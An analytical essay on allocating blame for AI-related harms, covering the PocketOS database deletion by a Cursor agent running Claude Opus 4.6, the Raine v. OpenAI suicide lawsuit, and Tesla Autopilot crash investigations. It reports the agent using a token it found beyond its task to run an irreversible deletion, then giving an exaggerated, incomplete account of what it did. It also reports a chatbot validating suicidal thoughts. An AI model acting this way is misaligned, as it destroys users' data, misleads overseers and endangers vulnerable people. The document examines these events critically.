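On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

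The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete command, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

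The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The widely repeated claim that the agent had destroyed every backup was wrong, because Railway kept separate disaster backups off site.

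Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and left the model's responsibility for a later article. He also wrote that the suppliers' failings had made the incident "not only possible but inevitable". "Possible" is well supported, but "inevitable" would mean that practically any agent in the same position would have deleted the volume, and he offered no comparison to show that.

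### Four contributing causes

**The model.** Nobody asked Opus 4.6 to delete anything. It apparently assumed the volume belonged to staging, used a credential nobody had given it for the task, and didn't ask before doing something irreversible. Crane stressed that PocketOS was paying for a flagship model, so no supplier could tell him he should have bought a better one. This is a fair defence of PocketOS, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't at fault. A highly capable model can still be more inclined than others to work around an obstacle without asking, and its capability helps it find a workaround.

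**Cursor.** The company advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, but they didn't stop this one. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. That shows a scaffold fault in the earlier case, not in the PocketOS deletion. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking him, which is an important missing detail.

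**Railway.** Abdelwahab gave the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request. The agent had used an older endpoint (an address to which programs send commands) that deleted volumes immediately, whereas the same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had at first said that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

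PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Crane answers that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. His answer is good on the token but weaker on the backups, since Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

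| Contributing cause | A change that would probably have prevented the loss | Response by the time Railway recovered the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | Asking before deleting | No statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Scaffold (Cursor) | Blocking the command until a person approved it | No statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Host (Railway) | Delaying the deletion, or issuing a narrower token | 48-hour delay on all deletions, including backups; review of how customers choose tokens |
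| Customer (PocketOS) | Keeping the token away from the agent | Offered to work with Railway on better tools |

Each party could truthfully say that somebody else might have prevented the loss. Dividing the blame by counting causes doesn't settle much either. If all four causes were necessary, the averaging method used earlier for models A and B would give each a quarter of the blame. But an investigator could reasonably split Railway's part into the broad token, the immediate deletion and the location of the backups. With six causes, Railway's share rises to a half and the model's falls to a sixth, though nothing about the incident has changed. A long supply chain therefore tends to shrink the model's apparent share, because every extra supplier adds faults to the list while the model is counted only once.

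Railway made its changes within days. Its dashboard already delayed deletions, so it only needed to extend the delay to the API. The delay protects customers from any agent and from their own mistakes, but it also makes evidence about models harder to collect. If an agent deletes the wrong volume today, the customer can restore it and will probably never write about it, so outsiders won't learn how often each model does this. The protection is well worth the lost evidence, but the absence of further disasters at Railway would not show that the models had improved.

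Abdelwahab did describe the agent's behaviour as a cause. He wrote that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that it had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But he attributed this to agents in general, remarking that "a next word predictor" will do what such a machine does. On that view, customers have no reason to prefer one model to another. Railway also recommended its own agent and its connection for AI tools in the post, so general doubts about agents with raw API access suited its business.

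### Blame that reached the wrong firm

Readers could blame different parties depending on which coverage they saw. Among the headlines the AI Incident Database collected, PC Gamer's refers only to "AI", while Tom's Hardware's names both Cursor and Claude. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

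Other accounts moved the blame towards the customer. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly to a test environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation went further, attributing the loss partly to a decision to give the agent production access. However, Crane and Abdelwahab both describe an agent that found a stored token and used it. Leaving the token there was careless, and in practice it did give the agent access. But that is a different mistake from deliberately granting access, and the model's conduct matters much more when the agent used a token it happened to find.

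*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), a trade press article, introduced Cursor as a tool "which is operated by Anthropic". The article also says, correctly, that Claude powers Cursor. But a reader who remembers the introduction will hold Anthropic responsible for Cursor's guardrails and overlook Anysphere, which built them. In the selection model, such failures are wrongly charged.

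The error also obscures the fact that customers can replace the model and the coding tool separately. Cursor offers several models, and Claude is available through other tools, so customers can change whichever they distrust, the model or Cursor's guardrails, and keep the other. A reader who thinks that one firm runs both will probably keep both or drop both, so neither firm learns from lost sales which part was at fault. Anthropic may well deserve some blame for what its model did, but this reader would be blaming it for Cursor's guardrails.

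Such errors can persist for months. In September, Smith (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent had found an AWS key. The token was Railway's, so the mistake implicated Amazon, which had no reported part in the incident. Other coverage blames the whole industry. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents an alleged deletion of 48,000 files by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a "terrifying warning about AI agents". Readers who follow the headline's advice will trust every agent less, including any that would have asked before deleting anything.

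### The agent's written confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane published the reply as a confession and described it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

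The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain itself generates new text from the material in its context, which here included its instructions, the commands it had run, their result and a question from an unhappy customer. A different model that had no part in the deletion could probably write much the same confession from the same log, and to the extent that it could, the confession adds no evidence beyond the log.

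The agent's apology is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, because an apology was likely whether the cause was a lasting disposition, a confusing API or an unlucky choice of words that the model would rarely repeat. The question presupposed that the agent was responsible, and training often rewards models for agreeing with the people they talk to. If the agent had blamed Railway, few people would have accepted its answer as proof, and its statement against itself needs the same caution.

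The confession is also inaccurate and incomplete. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which act on the stored history of a program's code, but the agent sent a request to Railway's API. The agent was right that deleting a database is worse, and the rule's purpose plainly covers it, but "every principle" is an exaggeration. More seriously, the published text never mentions the token, which the agent took from an unrelated file. Taking it is the step that most suggests a disposition to go beyond the task.

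Parts of the agent's account can still help an investigator who checks them. If the agent had written before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, the log would support its claim to have guessed. Crane says the rules it cited match Cursor's documented instructions and those of PocketOS. So the model probably had a warning against destructive commands and went ahead anyway. This counts against the model, or against relying on written rules to restrain it, whether or not the agent apologised.

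A confession also doesn't necessarily direct blame at the model. Crane used this one mainly as proof that Cursor's safety rules had failed. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a production environment with a test one. The title quotes the agent's message that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov's lesson for the developer who lost it was about the consequences of unlimited permissions.

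The two incidents look alike and both involved Anthropic's models, which is reason to investigate whether the models share a disposition but doesn't establish that they do. Replit's agent also deleted a production database, and Google's Antigravity erased a drive. A widely used model will also appear in more incidents even if it fails no more often than other models. To find out whether Opus 4.6 was unusually likely to delete PocketOS's data, an investigator would have to recreate the mismatched credential and the stray token in a harmless copy of the system, then count how often each of several models deletes the volume.

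## The user blamed: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for schoolwork the previous September, and increasingly confided in it about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint says that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

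OpenAI both trained GPT-4o and ran the service, so it had no separate operator to blame. The overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that spring can't explain Adam's conversations, because it came out two weeks after his death.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) reproduces the central passage, in which OpenAI says that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to the harm, in whole or in part.

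In its defense, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

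Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230, a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Blame for harmful words then falls on whoever wrote them. This suits a social network better than a chatbot, since ChatGPT generated its own replies.

Most of these points could be true and the model could still be at fault. Adam's history may well have contributed to his death, but it also made him the kind of user OpenAI had built its safeguards for. The 100 referrals show that the safeguards often worked, but not what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time.

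Outsiders had little chance to check the full chats. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of them, and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. The company added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### The family's reply

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* argues that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices, including constant availability, excessive agreement, humanlike expressions of empathy and a memory that stored intimate details.

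The complaint also describes two changes to OpenAI's rules. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI stopped telling the model to refuse to discuss self-harm and told it to let users feel heard and stay in the conversation. In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care with them. According to the complaint, Adam then went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

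That sequence is weak evidence that the February change caused the increase, because a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more anyway. OpenAI could test this by checking whether other users' conversations about self-harm also grew longer after February. Even if they did, ChatGPT may not have changed on the date of the rule, because a new written rule affects a chatbot only once the company retrains the model or rewrites its instructions. The 2024 change is also defensible, since a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

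The family has a stronger argument about foreseeability. An unauthorised use can still be easy to foresee, and companies often prohibit a use because they expect some people to try it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that the company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it can hardly have found this general kind of use unforeseeable. OpenAI could more plausibly make the narrower claim that it could not have foreseen a user continuing past 100 referrals to help and getting harmful replies.

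That claim depends on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards could weaken. In the post, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. This pattern would explain both the referrals OpenAI counted and the replies the family quoted. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. If it knew before April 2025, the narrower claim fails too.

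### Misuse or a property of the model

A long conversation could produce a harmful reply even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model answers 1% of risky messages unsafely, and each answer is independent. After 100 such messages, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 63%, and after 300 it is 95%. OpenAI described a worse problem, a failure rate that rises as the conversation grows. Investigators could distinguish the two by comparing the failure rate at the start of many conversations with the rate several hundred messages later.

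In either case, the user determines how many messages there are, but the model and its safeguards determine how often a message of a given kind gets an unsafe answer. Similarly, a driver chooses to go down a long hill and might have used a lower gear, but some brakes fade sooner than others. Persistence is also a poor example of misuse because ChatGPT is a product for extended conversation.

If Adam deliberately got around a refusal, his conduct contributed to the replies he received. But how easily a user can bypass a safeguard is still a property of the system, and it can differ between models facing the same user.

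In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians made this kind of comparison between answers from GPT-4o and an October 2025 version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers, on a sample of 630. This is the avoidable share calculated earlier for Kiro, except that GPT-4o is compared with another model instead of with engineers. If both models faced the same conversations, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would have removed about half of its undesired answers without any change in the users.

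OpenAI ran the comparison itself and chose the conversations for their difficulty. Across its mental-health tests, clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-5 also did not exist when Adam died, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had a safer model to offer him. But it does count against any explanation that blames only users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT’s blame for teen’s suicide*, one OpenAI developer described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned". This also points to a problem in the model, though it is one employee's remark and not a company finding.

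Much of OpenAI's answer concerns the cause of Adam's death, which is a separate question from the cause of ChatGPT's replies. Nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot, and a jury could reasonably doubt that it made the difference. Researchers can still investigate the replies by rerunning the conversations. Even if a jury found that ChatGPT did not cause the death, GPT-4o might be unusually likely to give such replies, and customers would be mistaken to read the verdict as clearing the model.

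### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share was unchanged, about 1.35 million people a week were having such conversations.

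These figures measure distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change its estimates, and that its detection produces false positives. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives, unless OpenAI corrected for this.

Still, even a rare failure would affect many people. If one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people received a seriously harmful reply each week, there would be 120 cases a week and more than 6,000 a year. OpenAI could truthfully say that only one in 6.7 million weekly users was affected, and each family could believe that theirs was the only case.

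OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and improved model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its self-harm standards by 65%, but it has not given the rate itself. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 1,000 bad responses to 350 or from 100,000 to 35,000.

OpenAI's figures for long conversations are hard to compare. In October 2025, it claimed over 95% reliability on long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. Seven months later, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%". A score of 95% can't rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test or meant something else by the percentage. OpenAI still called recognising risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

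In one of its 2026 changes, OpenAI altered the scaffold to give ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations when those conversations were relevant to a serious safety concern. A user can show warning signs in one conversation and make a dangerous request in another, where it seems harmless by itself. A model can't connect the two without information from the earlier conversation, however well it is trained.

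### What more lawsuits add

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other suits against OpenAI asked the California courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request and brought 12 suits into one proceeding in San Francisco. OpenAI had supported the request, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff had opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating trial judge took over, so OpenAI's pending request for a pause was no longer needed.

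The number of suits has grown since. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge on 24 July 2026 that the total could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift adds that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

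When different people describe similar replies, it is harder to blame what happened in the Raine case on one unusually vulnerable and determined user. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations in the first 12 cases as reinforcing delusional beliefs, endorsing suicidal thoughts and contributing to psychological deterioration. These cases involve different users of the same product, which on Kelley's covariation test points to the product as the cause.

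Some of the later cases also lack features that OpenAI emphasised in its answer to the Raines. One of the October suits concerns a 15-year-old who, his lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems. If so, such a history can't explain his death, although his family may not have known everything about his state of mind.

In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o coached her to stop taking her medication. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that she had used a model since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died. The spokesperson's reply reassures other users only if the model's behaviour was part of the problem.

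The number of suits is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gives disturbing replies. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Lawyers can choose the most disturbing transcripts from a very large pool, so 50 suits with similar transcripts could arise whether the model gives such replies often or rarely. The count also misses cases in which families never see the conversations and so have no reason to sue.

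The complaints resemble each other partly because lawyers borrow from one another. Lawyers from three other organisations filed the petition to coordinate the cases, and their supporting memorandum lists ChatGPT's harmful features in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint. The similarities between the transcripts are the ones that matter. A random sample of long conversations with users at risk would be better evidence than any number of lawsuits, and OpenAI is in the best position to collect that sample.

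In some other lawsuits over ChatGPT, the user deserves far more of the blame. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in October 2026 that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In one of the Florida cases, it also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the gunman's questions looked ordinary, that argument is stronger here than in the Raine case, where Adam had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

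In April 2026, a federal judge in California let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), he was deciding whether a similar state case should displace it, not who was at fault. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. A state can investigate more widely than a bereaved family, so its evidence could be less skewed toward extreme cases.

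### Whom the law allows a company to blame

California law can treat misuse as a complete defence or as a reason to divide fault, and OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" allows for both. A manufacturer must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves it was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee. Otherwise the jury can apply comparative fault, dividing responsibility between the parties in percentages, as a Florida jury did for Tesla and a driver. The jury would judge Adam by what one could expect of a young person of his age and experience.

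Comparative fault allows a jury to recognise several causes at once, which is better than choosing one. But the percentages of fault must add up to 100, while the contributions of causes need not, as the example of models A and B showed. If a jury assigned Adam 60% of the fault, it would not follow that a safer model would have prevented only 40% of such deaths.

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It expressly allows them to dispute causation and foreseeability and to argue that other people were at fault. OpenAI's misuse defence depends on those arguments, so AB 316 would hardly affect it. Because companies can no longer use the AI's autonomy as a defence, they may rely more on blaming users.

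The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does more to help injured people prove their case. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so the argument that ChatGPT isn't one would fail there. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But a court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court will presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

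A further presumption applies when a product is so technically complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. Showing that the defect or link is likely can then be enough. A family in the Raines' position could use the transcripts and the company's test results to argue that the model's safeguards probably weakened. The company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the model rarely gave such replies in controlled reruns. Courts can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

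In the selection model, these presumptions should raise the attribution share, because fewer faults in an AI model would go unattributed to it for lack of proof. They would also cause more AI models to be wrongly blamed when a company can't show that its product was sound. The duty to disclose doesn't have this drawback, because logs and test results can be used to clear an AI model as well as to implicate it.

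## The driver blamed: Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers have been taking the blame for crashes involving driver assistance for about a decade, since well before AI agents were in wide use. The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Tesla built Autopilot and decides where owners can switch it on, so it is both developer and operator, and the driver is the user.

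In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, inspected the car and the scene of the fatal crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Tesla tells drivers to supervise Autopilot, and this driver apparently didn't, so inattention seems enough to explain the crash.

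### Why each crash points to the driver

Driver inattention would seem enough to explain a crash however badly Tesla had designed the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that Autopilot misses 1,000 dangerous obstacles in every 100 million miles. If the car checks strictly that drivers are paying attention, they catch 99.9% of these obstacles and one crash happens. If the check is lax, they catch 99% and ten crashes happen. Under either design, every crash involves an inattentive driver, because an attentive one would have braked. Someone who investigates the crashes one at a time will therefore find driver error each time and miss that the lax design leads to ten times as many.

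Elish uses the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot crashes as a group in August 2021, after Teslas using the system had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier collisions. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 NHTSA had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had caused 15 injuries and one death. The agency then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002, to examine whether Autopilot was making drivers worse at supervising it, which investigators could not have determined from a single crash.

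NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It sorted them as follows:

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
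| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Car was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a more advanced Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The sorting also protected Tesla from unfair blame for 246 of the 956 crashes, about a quarter. In those, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated.

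NHTSA looked most closely at the frontal crashes. For 109 of them, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a similar set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA also found that the drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement, which weakens these figures as evidence against them. Tesla's check relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. When hundreds of people fail in the same way while passing the same check, the check is a plausible common cause.

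NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems, the comparison Kelley called consensus, and found Tesla to be an outlier. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, which could discourage them from staying involved. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself, while competitors favour words such as "assist".

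NHTSA concluded in its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), that a "weak driver engagement system" was inappropriate for Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". Drivers expected more of the system than it could do, and this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA attributed the crashes both to drivers' misuse of the system and to a design that made that misuse likely.

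NHTSA did not show that Tesla drivers crash more often per mile than drivers using competing systems. It avoided comparing raw report counts, which would have been unfair to Tesla because many Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while most of the other companies it questioned rely mainly on customers' claims. The investigation gives good evidence that Autopilot's design contributed to the crashes, but it does not estimate how many of the 467 crashes a better design would have prevented.

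### The recall and later investigations

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Although Tesla accepted a fault in its product, it put the driver's misuse in the title of its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. The notice described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

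The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and additional controls. It didn't restrict Autosteer to the highways for which Tesla's manual said it was intended. NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another the same day to check whether the recall had worked. The agency told Tesla of 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved frontal impacts or accidental disengagement. These crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but nobody can calculate a crash rate to tell whether it helped without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven.

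NHTSA later began investigating Full Self-Driving, which also requires a supervising driver. In October 2024, the agency began examining crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. A year later, it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Tesla can still say that the driver should have intervened. But when a car on Full Self-Driving runs a red light, the software has made the first mistake, so driver inattention is a less complete explanation than it seemed in the Autopilot crashes.

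### The order that made pooling possible

NHTSA could collect so many cases because it had ordered companies to report them. It issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and, according to Inside Global Tech (2021), served it on 108 carmakers, technology companies and others. The order covers Level 2 systems and more automated ones, and originally required companies to report serious crashes within 24 hours.

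More than half of the 956 crashes (510) reached the investigation through this order. The findings rest on 467 crashes, some of which had more than one source. Of these, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, and only 12 in complaints from vehicle owners to NHTSA. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would have seen fewer than 3% of the 467. Owners had little reason to complain if they thought they had failed to pay attention.

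The order also requires companies to report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A count of only those crashes with Autopilot active at the moment of impact would omit many of the 111 in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without realising it.

Even compulsory reporting misses crashes, because a company can't report one it doesn't know about. A Tesla may fail to transmit crash data if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through transmitted data. In June 2025, a revised version of the reporting order took effect. It kept the basic structure but "significantly eases some of the reporting obligations", according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Crashes that no longer qualify for reporting are therefore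 left out of the data as well. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts judge one crash at a time. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which had raised the car's speed from 45 to 62 miles per hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the SUV. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking."

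Tesla usually blames the driver in such cases, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Many other suits ended in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). A settlement can compensate a family without the public ever learning what part Autopilot played in the crash.

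McGee's carelessness gave Tesla a strong case. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that he alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, as the car had warned him it would. Sensors detected a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. He admitted that he knew he was responsible for stopping at the sign, and that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla also said that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the collision.

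Some of these points are weaker than they look. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. But the pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) puts the alert about braking 66 seconds before the crash and lists no further alert until Autopilot shut itself off, 1.65 seconds before impact. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not alert McGee to any of them. His hand on the wheel satisfied Tesla's check while his eyes were on the floor, the same weakness NHTSA found across hundreds of crashes.

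Tesla's records also showed that McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in three months of ownership, in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, then switched Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the final trip. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the 2023 recall update would "probably" have suspended him from using Autopilot that day, but she conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

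In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. In *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Stempel (2025) quoted her view that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

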